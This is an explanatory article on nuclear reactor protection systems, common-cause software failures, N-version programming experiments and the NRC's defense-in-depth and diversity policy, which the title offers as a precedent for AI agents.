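# Nuclear regulators' caution about digital safety systems as a precedent for AI agents

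## What do reactor safety systems do, and how can they all fail at once?

A nuclear power plant uses the heat of a chain reaction to make steam, which drives a generator. Control rods absorb neutrons, slowing the reaction as they enter the core and stopping it when they all drop in. The sensors, logic and actuators (motors, valves, breakers) that measure the plant's condition and act on it are called instrumentation and control. Most of this equipment runs the plant from day to day, while a smaller part is on standby for emergencies. The reactor protection system shuts the reactor down automatically when a measurement passes a limit. The engineered safety features actuation system starts emergency cooling, closes off the containment building and performs similar functions.

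In the United States both systems are classed as safety-related, meaning that a plant relies on them in an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, applies its strictest quality rules to safety-related equipment. An owner who wants to replace such equipment may need a license amendment, which the NRC must approve in advance. For changes with less effect on safety, the federal rule 10 CFR 50.59 lets the owner proceed without prior approval, and the industry calls these 50.59 changes.

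### From sensor to pump

Both systems must act when a reactor loses feedwater. In a pressurized water reactor, the most common American type, hot water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water. Feedwater pumps replenish that supply. If they stop, the water level in the steam generators falls and the core can no longer shed its heat there. Designers plan for this. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*, written for a French-designed reactor, groups loss of feedwater with events that are nearly all "anticipated operational occurrences", the NRC's term for events it expects at least once in a plant's life.

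The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text on reactors that Westinghouse designed, describes how the safety system detects a low water level in a steam generator. Sensors in each steam generator send a continuous electrical signal that tracks the water level. Each signal goes to a bistable, an electronic switch with an adjustable threshold. In the plant the manual describes, the threshold for a very low level is 11.5 percent on the gauge. When the level falls to that threshold, the bistable's output drops to zero volts, and a relay opens in each of two separate logic cabinets, train A and train B.

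A channel is one sensor with its own electronics, and each train counts the channels that have tripped. Once two of the three level channels on any one steam generator have tripped, the train cuts the current to a coil that holds a large circuit breaker closed, and a spring opens the breaker. The two breakers, one per train, are in series on the line that powers the rod drives, so opening either one cuts the power. The drives then release the rods, which fall into the core under their own weight and stop the chain reaction.

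Other measurements cover the same event. The system also trips the reactor when steam leaves a steam generator faster than feedwater enters it and the water level there is low. If heat builds up in the reactor's own cooling water, the pressure in that water rises from its normal 2,235 pounds per square inch, and four pressure channels are set to trip the reactor at 2,385. The operators also have a manual switch, wired independently of the automatic circuits.

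Radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat after the reaction stops, so the plant still needs water in its steam generators. To supply it, the engineered safety features actuation system starts the auxiliary feedwater pumps. A typical plant, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Auxiliary Feedwater Reliability Study*, has two pumps with electric motors and one that runs on the plant's own steam. Low water in one steam generator usually starts the electric pumps, and low water in two or more starts all three. At most plants with three pumps, any one is enough. But at most plants these pumps can keep up only with a steam load below 5 percent of full flow. They cannot cool a reactor that is still running, so the control rods have to go in first.

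The two halves of this sequence respond differently to a loss of electricity. The trip breakers open when current disappears, so a dead power supply tends to shut the reactor down. The pumps start only when the logic sends current to a relay, so they won't start if that circuit is dead.

Failure to trip would be rare but very dangerous. According to the NRC manual, if the protection system were certain to fail, the frequency of core damage would be 1,300 times its estimated value at the Surry plant in Virginia and 450 times at Sequoyah in Tennessee.

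### Why four channels and two votes

A protection system can fail by doing nothing when the plant needs a shutdown, or by shutting the plant down when nothing is wrong. In *Reliability Study*, Eide, Beck and colleagues (1998) reviewed some 15,000 records from Westinghouse plants from 1984 to 1995 and sorted equipment failures by this distinction. They classed a breaker that stayed closed despite a valid signal as an unsafe failure, and one that opened by itself as a safe failure.

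A needless shutdown is considered safe, but it stops the turbine and the sale of electricity. It can also lead the plant to shut off its main feedwater, leaving it dependent on the emergency pumps. Designers therefore want to avoid both needless shutdowns and missed ones, but with only one or two channels, they can make one less likely only by making the other more likely.

Suppose that each channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to respond when the plant needs it and a 1 in 1,000 chance of tripping falsely over some period, and that the channels fail independently.

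| Channels that must agree | System fails to act when needed | System acts when not needed |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One of two | 1 in a million | 2 in 1,000 |
| Two of two | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Two of three | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |
| Two of four | 4 in a billion | 6 in a million |

Two-out-of-three voting already does well on both counts. The fourth channel helps when another is out of service, either because it has broken or because technicians are testing it while the reactor runs. If they bypass one channel of four, the other three work as two-out-of-three and can still shut the reactor down if one of them fails. If they bypass one of three, the remaining two must both work. Alternatively, technicians can set the channel under test to the tripped position, and then any one of the other three shuts the reactor down. This is more cautious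 but makes a false shutdown more likely. In 1986 Westinghouse received the NRC's approval to bypass channels during tests.

### Redundancy, diversity and defense in depth

Voting works only if the channels are independent. The NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Controls (I&C)* page lists independence as a basic principle for these systems, along with redundancy, diversity with defense in depth, and deterministic behavior, which means that the same inputs always produce the same response within a known time.

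Redundancy, the simplest of these ideas, means installing several copies of the same equipment so that the system still works if one fails. Independence means keeping a problem in one copy from spreading to the others. At a Westinghouse plant, each channel has its own power source, cable trays and cabinet, so a fire or short circuit in one should not affect the others.

Diversity means using different equipment or methods for the same purpose, so that one flaw does not disable them all. The steam-driven pump is there because a blackout could stop both electric ones. Water level and coolant pressure are diverse signs of the same problem. The trip breaker has one coil that opens it by losing current and another that opens it by receiving current.

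Defense in depth means using successive layers of protection, each meant to work if the one before it fails. In the feedwater case, the ordinary control system is meant to keep the water level steady. If it can't, the control rods drop and the emergency pumps start, and the operators can trigger either one by hand. The containment building is the last layer, in case the fuel is damaged anyway.

### When the copies fail together

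Redundancy offers little protection against a common-cause failure, in which several redundant parts fail at about the same time from one shared cause. That cause can be minor. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in 1983, the coils that should have released the trip breakers failed to do so, and the operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. A year later, at a boiling-water reactor, the wrong seating material affected all the small pilot valves that send the control rods in. Idaho National Laboratory ranks that case as the most significant of its kind in boiling-water reactors.

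Even a small proportion of shared failures makes the four-channel system above much less reliable. Two-out-of-four voting needs two working channels, so the system fails to act when three or four have failed. If each channel fails independently with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance of this is 4 × 0.001³ × 0.999 + 0.001⁴, or about 4 in a billion. If 1 percent of each channel's failures instead come from a cause that disables all four together, that shared failure has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and independent failures add almost nothing to it. The system is then about 2,500 times more likely to fail, although each channel appears exactly as reliable as before when tested alone.

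Adding more channels does not help. With a fifth channel, and two votes still enough for a trip, the chance of the system failing through independent faults would fall to about 5 in a trillion, but the chance of a shared failure would still be 1 in 100,000. More reliable channels help only to the extent that they also reduce shared failures.

Common causes account for nearly all the estimated failures in two studies of real systems. Eide and colleagues estimated that the automatic part of a Westinghouse system would fail about 2.2 times in 100,000 demands, and attributed about 95 percent of those failures to common causes. They built the estimate from records of component failures because the whole system had not failed in any of 1,845 unplanned shutdowns, too few to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000. For another manufacturer's plants, the NRC's *Combustion Engineering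 Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* gives 6.5 to 7.5 failures per million demands, about 99 percent of them from common causes.

The shared weakness can also lie outside the sensor channels. Nearly half of the Westinghouse figure came from two identical circuit cards, one in each logic train, that drive the breaker coils. In 1989, maintenance work disabled both cards at one plant while the reactor was shut down, and staff found the fault before restart. The manual switch bypasses those cards. When Eide and colleagues took into account that an operator might press it, the estimate fell by about three quarters, to 5.5 per million. The switch helps because it adds diversity, and a second pair of the same cards would probably have lowered the estimate much less.

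### What identical software changes

The plants described so far use analog electronics, which handle a signal as a continuously varying voltage or current. Their bistables and logic cards switch on and off but contain no software, and "digital" in this field generally means equipment that runs on software. Reactors now operating in the United States began with analog systems. *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure* (Benner and Arndt, 2021) describes more than thirty years of industry work on replacing them.

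Analog parts drift and wear out, usually at different times. About 80 percent of the common-cause events in the Combustion Engineering study came from normal wear or from parts outside their specifications, and only 7 percent came from design and manufacturing. Most of the wear and specification events left the equipment degraded but still working, and regular tests have a fair chance of catching such problems early.

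Software does not wear out, so its faults are design faults, present in every copy from the day of installation. As Benner and Arndt put it, the "manufacturing" of software lies in the coding, and the same code goes into every redundant channel. The four channels also monitor the same plant at the same time, so they receive nearly the same inputs. If an unusual combination of readings triggers an error in one channel, it will very likely trigger the same error in the other three. Voting cannot catch an error that all four channels make.

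Nearly all failures of this kind are shared between channels, whereas the worked example assumed 1 percent. If a channel's whole 1 in 1,000 failure rate came from one flaw in common code, the four-channel system would fail as often as a single channel, which is 250,000 times more often than if the channels failed independently. Good safety software should fail far less than 1 time in 1,000, but the true rate is hard to estimate because it depends on how often the plant will enter a state the programmers did not foresee, which can't be determined by counting broken parts. Dorman (2022), writing as the NRC's executive director for operations in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation*, said there was still too little experience to support confident estimates.

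Digital equipment also combines functions that analog equipment keeps apart. In an analog Westinghouse cabinet, one module in each channel handles temperature and another handles pressure. Eagle-21, a microprocessor-based replacement, does both in a single module. It also tests itself continuously and reveals most faults almost at once, whereas the analog version could hide one until the next quarterly test. Dorman, too, credited digital technology with better reliability. The estimated failure rate with Eagle-21 was 2.0 in 100,000, slightly better than with analog equipment. But that comparison reveals little about software, because the upgrade did not change the logic trains and breakers, where most of the risk lay. A flaw that no event had yet triggered also would not appear in failure records.

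Integration matters most when it combines several layers of protection. Suppose one software platform reads the water level and the coolant pressure, decides whether to trip the reactor, and starts the auxiliary pumps. In a loss of feedwater, a single software error could defeat both diverse measurements, leave the control rods up and keep the pumps off. The operators would still have their manual controls, unless those controls also ran through the same code.

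## Why did regulators fear software more than analog hardware?

Engineers worried about common-cause failure, in which redundant parts fail together, before anyone put a computer into a reactor's protection system. Dorman dates the concern to the mid-1960s. Under the NRC's general design criteria, its basic requirements for reactor designs, applicants must consider the possibility of such failures and use diverse components and principles of operation as far as is practical.

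For years the NRC was concerned that a protection system might fail to shut the reactor down after an ordinary upset, such as a loss of feedwater. Its staff warned that this could melt the core under certain conditions, and in 1980 they were still considering whether plants needed a separate backup for the protection system. They had mostly physical causes in mind. Benner and Arndt recall that reviewers had always treated common causes of failure as problems of environment or manufacturing and had generally left them out of design reviews.

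According to the NRC's file on the subject, *Digital Computer Protection System*, the first computers in reactor protection systems were at Arkansas Nuclear One, Unit 2, where they handled only two of the conditions for tripping the reactor. By 1978 the staff had recognized that criteria suited to analog equipment did not fit computers, and they listed the lack of a uniform way to review computers as an open issue. Two engineering societies published a joint standard for designing and verifying safety software in 1982, and the NRC endorsed it in 1985. By 1990 the staff's research needs included guidance on "Artificial Intelligence Systems" as well as microcomputers.

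Westinghouse's RESAR-414, a standard plant design of the late 1970s, raised the larger question of what happens when one computer system takes over most of a plant's protection. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the NRC's panel of outside experts, noted that changes from an earlier version included a new integrated protection system and emergency cooling with two independent trains instead of three. In NUREG-0493, a study of the design published in 1979, the NRC staff assumed common failures within the protection system and examined whether the remaining layers of defense would keep the plant safe. This was the first diversity and defense-in-depth assessment, and the NRC used it as a model for years.

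In September 1991, NRC staff sent the commissioners SECY-91-292, a paper on digital equipment in the new reactor designs then under review. According to a later NRC paper, SECY-91-292 said the staff would require some diversity, such as a reliable analog backup. The later paper warns that a common failure in digital equipment could remove more than one layer of protection at once, and names quality and diversity as the two main defenses. The commissioners adopted a similar policy in 1993.

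### Slow failures and sudden ones

Analog equipment had common-cause failures too, and some were serious. Wyman and Johnson (1997) collected examples in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*. At Salem, the trip breakers stuck because nobody had lubricated the pivots and the springs were too weak to overcome the friction. Relays of a widely used type cracked, melted or became coated with vaporized insulation, and then failed to change state when the current stopped.

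Analog parts with a shared defect usually failed one at a time, because small differences in manufacture, temperature and use spread the failures out. The failures therefore looked unrelated until somebody examined the parts. Preckshot made the same point for the NRC in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994), writing that engineers could usually assume that common-mode failures in analog equipment came from slow processes.

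Wyman and Johnson overstate a little when they write that no large number of identical devices had ever failed at nearly the same time. One of their own examples is a boiling-water reactor where 76 of 185 control rods failed to insert fully. Rods in these reactors cannot insert properly if water has collected in the tank that receives the discharge from their drives. Redundant parts in analog plants could therefore fail together suddenly, but mostly through something they physically shared.

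A software fault can make redundant computers fail at the same time, because they run the same code on nearly the same readings. Wyman and Johnson point out that careful quality control does not help and can even hurt, because it makes the copies more alike.

### What testing can establish

Shared flaws are dangerous, but two papers from 1993 explain why it is hard to find them all by testing. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini considered critical systems in general, including reactor shutdown. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, were thinking mainly of aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

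Butler and Finelli write that because software does not wear out, a program in a sense has no reliability at all and is either correct or incorrect. Its input varies, however, so a "failure rate" for software is the chance that the plant will produce a combination of readings on which the program goes wrong.

The combinations of events that make software fail are hard to find. An analog circuit behaves continuously, so a small change in input produces a small change in output. Engineers can test it at a limited number of points and use physical models to predict the rest. A program may work correctly at 11.4 percent and 11.6 percent but fail at 11.5, because a programmer wrote "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". Engineers can also load a beam far beyond normal and infer that it is safe below that load, but they can't test software this way. Software failures, as Littlewood and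 Strigini put it, come from particular and non-obvious combinations of events, and there is usually no identifiable stress to increase.

Software often has too many possible inputs to test them all. A program that reads four sensors, each as a 16-bit number, has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, which would take about 580,000 years to test at a million tests a second. Most programs also remember earlier readings, which multiplies the number again. The faults that survive ordinary debugging can be extremely rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

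The alternative is statistical. Testers draw realistic demands at random, run the program on each, and count failures. If the program fails on a fraction p of demands, the chance that it gets through n independent ones without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that p is below a given limit, testers need enough clean tests that a program exactly at the limit would have had no more than a 5 percent chance of passing them all:

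(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 demands, the number of tests, n, is 29,956. As a rule of thumb, n is three divided by the failure probability. The last column below assumes that each test simulates an accident for ten minutes on a single rig.

| Failure probability to be ruled out | Failure-free tests needed | Time on one rig |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 weeks |
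| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 7 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 6 years |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 57 years |

Real shutdowns are too rare to supply such numbers. Eide and colleagues counted 1,845 at Westinghouse plants over a twelve-year period, and at that rate 30,000 would take nearly two centuries.

All the tests must also succeed. If one fails and the programmers correct the fault, the result is a new program, and the correction may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule that out except another long run without failures. Debugging also improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. After 40 failures in one command-and-control system they examined, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time between failures. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70.

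They found that someone whose only evidence is 1,000 hours without a failure should give only even odds that the next 1,000 hours will be free of failures too. If all ten products of a development method have succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, the probability that the eleventh succeeds is 11/12, far below the confidence a safety system needs.

For aircraft, testing would take far too long to show that a system meets the reliability requirement. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

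A reactor protection system is easier to test than aircraft flight controls, which people who cite these papers against digital protection sometimes miss. Flight controls must work continuously, while a protection system has to act only on rare demands, so its target is a failure probability per demand. Seven months of testing is feasible, and ten rigs could do it in three weeks. Butler and Finelli calculated that, with a tenth of a second per test, a system that received one input a day would need 1.32 years of testing to meet the same billion-to-one target. They treated such slow systems as outside their subject, and warned that tests on them would usually take longer than a tenth of a second.

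The formula holds only if the test demands are realistic, meaning that they resemble real ones in kind and frequency. This is hard to ensure for reactors because real accidents are too rare to provide much of a sample, so someone has to imagine them. If the people who wrote the requirements never thought of a situation, the people who design the tests may well miss it too, and then 30,000 clean results are no evidence that the software can handle it.

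### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

If identical programs fail together, one remedy is to write several different ones and let them vote, which engineers call N-version programming. If three programs fail independently, two-out-of-three voting works for them as it does for sensor channels, reducing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 to about 3 in a million. This improvement depends on independence, which early proponents assumed.

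Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They gave one specification to 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss the work. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each student received 15 sample cases for debugging, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set of tests so that the testing would not filter out the same faults everywhere. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

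Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 cases with two or more failures. Knight and Leveson's test statistic for this difference was 100.51, and anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 percent confidence.

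Some students made the same mistakes without copying from one another. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson identified in their first analysis involved programs from both universities. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not in a computer's rounded arithmetic.

Other joint failures had no common mistake behind them. In one case described in *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997), a National Research Council study written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, eight of the 27 programs went wrong when three points lay on a straight line. Five of the programmers had overlooked or mishandled one of the ways this can happen, one had chosen an inaccurate method, one had a rounding problem, and one had mistyped an index, which happened to matter only in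 this situation.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that independently written programs can fail together because some inputs are harder than others, so one program's failure is a sign that the input is hard. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, and that any program has a 10 percent chance of failing on a hard input and no chance of failing on an easy one. Each program then fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs. Two programs written independently fail together on 1 percent × 10 percent × 10 percent of inputs, or 1 in 10,000. Multiplying their separate failure rates would wrongly give 1 in a million.

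### The dispute over the experiment

N-version programming had committed supporters, chief among them Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He and several former students criticized the experiment in papers and talks. About five years after first presenting the experiment, Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quoted the objections and answered them one by one.

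The critics argued that the experiment had tested casual classroom programming, with no proper development method and only 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that reported failure rates. They said the 200 tests only determined which programs were admitted to the experiment, after the students had done their own testing. They also cited a study by Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together.

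The critics also claimed different results, citing a UCLA experiment with six programs in which they had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson's answer is convincing. A voter compares the programs' outputs, and two unrelated faults can make the same vote fail. The UCLA group had counted identical faults and had not published the failure data needed to test whether the programs failed independently. Its specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

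The best evidence against the critics came from NASA. A team involving four universities produced 20 programs, ran them on 921,000 cases, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The team included John Kelly, one of the former students who had criticized the earlier experiment.

The objection about scale is harder to dismiss, because the programs averaged 554 lines and nearly all the programmers were students with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson conceded that professionals might produce somewhat different results, but they doubted that joint failures would become rarer. Their most experienced participant had made some of the same errors as others. They concluded only that the programs did not fail independently on this problem, and that nobody should rely on independence where lives are at stake without further evidence.

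Their data still showed that diversity helped. Voting among three of the programs cut the average failure rate from 7 in 10,000 to 4 in 100,000, about 17 times better than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been roughly 1 in a million. In the NASA experiment the improvement was about thirtyfold. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence that several versions can be expected to do better than one.

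Cost long kept N-version programming rare, but language models now write programs cheaply, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports new experiments. However, every version still follows the same specification, so if the specification is wrong, all of them will be wrong in the same way. Wyman and Johnson cite evidence that errors in requirements cause much more trouble than errors in coding.

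### The 1997 report

In 1994, at the urging of the ACRS, the NRC commissioned a study from the National Research Council, which published it in 1997. (The Council is part of the US National Academies and is separate from the NRC, though they share initials.) The Council's committee endorsed the regulators' main position. It found that treating a common software failure as credible conformed to engineering practice, and it advised the NRC to keep doing so.

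Under 1996 guidelines, regulatory staff could accept that two digital systems doing the same job were different enough if they came from different vendors. The National Research Council committee rejected this "nameplate" diversity. Computers from different manufacturers often contain the same processor or run the same operating system, and even separately written software can share a mistake. In 1990 a mathematician noticed that a widely used mathematics package gave −4/3 for an integral whose value is 4/3. When others tried the problem on four more packages, three gave the same wrong answer, although different teams had written them in different languages and even different countries.

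The committee cited four studies in which programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One of the four further analyzed Knight and Leveson's programs, so the evidence came from three experiments, all with the same result.

Nor could anyone check diversity after the programs were written, because two programs may look different and compute exactly the same thing. A regulator wants two programs that never give the same wrong output for the same input. To prove that, an analyst would have to know where each program is wrong, and could then correct the errors.

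The committee preferred functional diversity, in which the second system does a different job. One computer might trip the reactor on low water in the steam generators and another on high coolant pressure. The two programs then have different specifications and inputs, and reviewers can judge whether they are independent much as they would for analog equipment.

### What the argument leaves open

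None of this establishes that software is less reliable than analog equipment. The committee noted that using different vendors or languages proves neither that two systems will fail together nor that they won't. The fear of common failures is also compatible with Dorman's view that digital technology improves reliability, because a digital system may fail less often in ordinary ways and still carry a small, unknown chance of failing everywhere at once.

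The evidence for analog reliability is also limited. By the formula above, 1,845 shutdowns without a failure show only that the failure probability of the Westinghouse system is below about 1 in 600. The much lower estimate of 2.2 in 100,000 came from adding up the failure rates of parts. Littlewood and Strigini observe that such calculations generally ignore design faults, because they assume that the design does what its designers intended. That assumption is reasonable for a bistable and a few relays, whose behavior an engineer can work through completely, but it would be a poor one for an analog system as complicated as a modern computer program. For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini argue that the advice to "build it in hardware instead" is usually no solution.

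They allow one exception, which is that building in hardware may force designers to keep a system simple, whereas designers are tempted to add functions to software because it is flexible. On this view, software is dangerous mainly because it makes complexity easy to add.

Complex software can also be very reliable in use. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on January 15, 1990.

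## What did the NRC require of digital safety systems?

Because nobody could measure how often safety software would fail, the NRC based its policy on the consequences of a failure. A plant owner who wants to install a digital protection system must assume that the software fails in every redundant copy at once, and show that the plant would still come safely through each accident in its safety analysis.

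The policy supplements older law. General Design Criterion 22 requires the use of techniques such as diversity as far as is practical. A separate rule makes certain standards of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) binding, including clauses on automatic protection, manual controls and displays. The newest standard the rule covers is the 1991 edition of IEEE 603, and in December 2025 the NRC proposed adopting the 2018 edition. In 1993, though, NRC staff told the commissioners that no existing requirement dealt adequately with the dangers of digital equipment.

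### The four points of 1993

In June 1992 NRC staff circulated a draft that called for a backup containing no software. They reported that computing experts broadly agreed on the need for such a backup in safety-critical systems, because the software's reliability was hard to estimate. After comments from the ACRS, the industry and manufacturers, the staff relaxed this proposal in SECY-93-087, the policy paper they sent to the commissioners in April 1993. It allowed a digital backup as long as the failure that disabled the main system would not affect it.

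The commissioners replied on July 21, 1993. Their wording, which appears in the NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087*, has four points:

1. The applicant must assess the defense in depth and diversity of the proposed system, to show that it has dealt adequately with vulnerabilities to common-cause failure.
2. The applicant must analyze each possible common-cause failure together with each event in the plant's safety analysis, and show that the design has enough diversity for all of them.
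3. If a common-cause failure could disable a safety function, the applicant must provide a diverse means of performing that function or a different one, and must document why the same failure is unlikely to disable the backup too.
4. The control room must have displays and controls, independent of the safety computers and different from them, so that operators can monitor the plant and start critical safety functions by hand.

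The staff had listed five critical functions: controlling the chain reaction, cooling the core, keeping enough water in the reactor, closing off the containment and keeping the containment intact.

The commissioners softened the staff's proposal in several places. They classed these common-cause failures as "beyond design-basis events", meaning they are possible but too unlikely for designers to have to plan for them in full. The applicant could therefore use "best-estimate" analysis, which assumes realistic conditions rather than the pessimistic ones assumed in ordinary accident analysis. This was probably the most valuable concession to owners, because it lets them count on working equipment that they might have to ignore in a stricter analysis.

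The staff had also wanted the manual controls to be "safety-grade". The commissioners removed that requirement, reasoning that the third point already allowed a lower-grade backup of sufficient quality. The printed text of the fourth point still contains the words, but Preckshot's 1994 version omits them. The staff had also wanted the controls hardwired and connected downstream of the last piece of safety software, so that an operator's command would not have to pass through the failed software. The commissioners kept this only as general guidance, to be applied case by case.

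### A loss of feedwater, with the software assumed to fail

Preckshot set out the method of assessment in 1994, revising the 1979 study of RESAR-414 after analysts had tried the study's approach on four other reactor designs. NRC reviewers now use the ninth revision of Branch Technical Position 7-19, *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024). The owners of the Oconee plant in South Carolina and the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania both had to get through such an assessment.

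Suppose the loss of feedwater described earlier happens at an imaginary plant where one digital platform, in four identical copies, both trips the reactor and starts the auxiliary feedwater pumps. The timings are also invented, but the rules are the NRC's.

The analyst starts by dividing the system into blocks. A block is the smallest part whose internal failure will not spread to other equipment, typically a single computer. An applicant may argue that two programs on one computer are separate because the operating system keeps them apart, but Preckshot found this hard to defend, since the operating system itself may fail. In the imaginary plant, the trip and the pump start run on the same computer, so they belong to one block and fail together.

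Next, the analyst assumes that this block fails in all four copies at the same moment, without naming the programming error. Preckshot thought it impossible to list every software error in any useful amount of time, and unnecessary, because many different errors lead to the same wrong output. The analyst assumes that the failed computers produce the most harmful credible output, which here means that the control rods stay up and the pumps stay off. The analyst also assumes that every other block works correctly and responds to whatever signals it receives, including false ones from the failed computers.

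The analyst then models the accident with realistic values for the plant's power, temperature, pressure and flow, and assumes that equipment unaffected by the software failure works. The analysis need not include a second, unrelated accident.

Other equipment then has to shut the reactor down. Another NRC rule requires plants to have equipment for an "anticipated transient without scram", an ordinary upset in which the rods fail to drop. This equipment need not be safety-related. The applicant can rely on it if it is of sufficient quality, responds to the accident in question and is not vulnerable to the same common-cause failure. If it ran on the same software platform as the protection system, it would almost certainly be vulnerable to that failure.

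Operators could start the pumps if the computers failed. Suppose the steam generators would boil dry 30 minutes after the shutdown, and crews in a simulator take 8 minutes to notice the falling water level and start the pumps. The NRC accepts an action like this if a human-factors review finds it feasible and reliable. The operators also need a water-level display that does not depend on the failed computers, and a switch that connects to the pumps downstream of those computers. If the generators would boil dry in only five minutes, the owner could not rely on the crew. The plant would need an automatic backup, and the owner would have to install a new diverse actuation system if no existing system could do the job.

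Finally, the analyst compares the result with the limits. The NRC expects a loss of feedwater to occur during a plant's life, so any radiation release must stay within 10 percent of the agency's dose guideline, and the vessel and pipes that hold the reactor's cooling water must remain intact. For a rarer accident, such as a large pipe break, the release may reach the full guideline, but the containment must also hold.

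The analyst repeats this for every event in the safety analysis and every set of identical blocks. Some of the worst cases involve a shared sensor. A faulty water-level signal that feeds both the ordinary control system and the protection system can cause an upset and hide it from the equipment meant to respond. An accident can also change conditions around the sensors so much that they give misleading readings, and Preckshot's remedy is to also measure a different variable.

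A large pipe break is especially difficult because the operators have so little time. For example, the NRC says an applicant might still justify relying on them if a leak-detection system could reveal a crack in time for the crew to act before the pipe breaks. The applicant would need to support this argument with the pipe's layout, fracture mechanics and the sensitivity of the detectors. The industry asked the staff to add another example, in which the analyst assumes that a pipe takes a realistic time to break open instead of breaking instantly. According to the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, the staff declined because methods of system analysis were outside the document's scope.

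Software can also start equipment when it isn't needed. The assessment has to cover these false actuations, though the analyst may assume that each one happens without any other accident under way. A partial response can be more dangerous than none. If emergency cooling starts in only one division while the display reports that everything has started, the operators may take longer to understand the situation than if no signal had been sent.

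### What counts as different

The third and fourth points both depend on a judgment that two pieces of equipment are unlikely to fail from the same cause. Preckshot distinguished six kinds of diversity and ranked the differences within each kind by how much they help.

| Kind of diversity | Most effective difference | Least effective difference |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analog and digital | Different arrangement of components |
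| Equipment | Different manufacturers with fundamentally different designs | Different versions of one design |
| Functional | Different physical mechanisms, such as dropping rods and adding boron, which absorbs neutrons | Different response times |
| Human | Different companies | Different testers or installers |
| Signal | Different quantities sensed by different physical effects, such as pressure and neutron flux | A second set of similar sensors for the same quantity |
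| Software | Different algorithms and logic | Different programming languages |

The six overlap. For example, a processor with a different architecture requires a different compiler (the program that turns code into machine instructions), and so removes one source of shared software errors. Programming language comes last because modern languages offer much the same features.

Preckshot considered an analog backup the clearest example of a system that counts as different from a digital one. Two digital systems on different computers from different manufacturers would count if they also had different software, or if they did somewhat different jobs using different measurements. If the same developer built both on similar equipment, they would probably need different software as well as different functions or measurements. This is stricter than the "nameplate" diversity that the National Research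 Council committee criticized in 1997. Preckshot had already noticed that two suppliers may buy the same circuit board from one manufacturer and sell it under their own labels.

He doubted some familiar methods. Experience had shown that pairing opposite kinds of circuit, as in the two coils of a trip breaker, helped less than engineers once supposed, and in software a programmer can create the same nominal difference with a single instruction that reverses a signal. Hiring a company new to reactor protection would add diversity, but that company might make basic mistakes that a more experienced one would avoid.

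Reviewers cannot determine from the ranking how much diversity is enough. NUREG/CR-7007, a 2010 report for the agency, offered sets of diversity strategies and a way to score the amount of diversity in a system. The NRC tells its reviewers that nobody has benchmarked the scoring method and that a score must not be the only justification. The decision still depends on engineering judgment and a written argument.

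### When an owner can avoid the full assessment

Branch Technical Position 7-19 is guidance for reviewers and does not bind owners, who may propose another way to meet the regulations. It calls for a more detailed assessment of more important equipment. A reactor protection system always needs the detailed version. The chiller that cools the control room is also safety-related, but it needs less scrutiny because the plant staff have other ways to control the temperature and can shut the reactor down if those fail. Equipment of the lowest importance may need no detailed assessment if its failure could not disable a safety function and it has no connection to anything more important. If two systems are connected, the reviewer judges both by the standard for the more important one. This matters for digital equipment because much of it shares networks, power supplies and displays.

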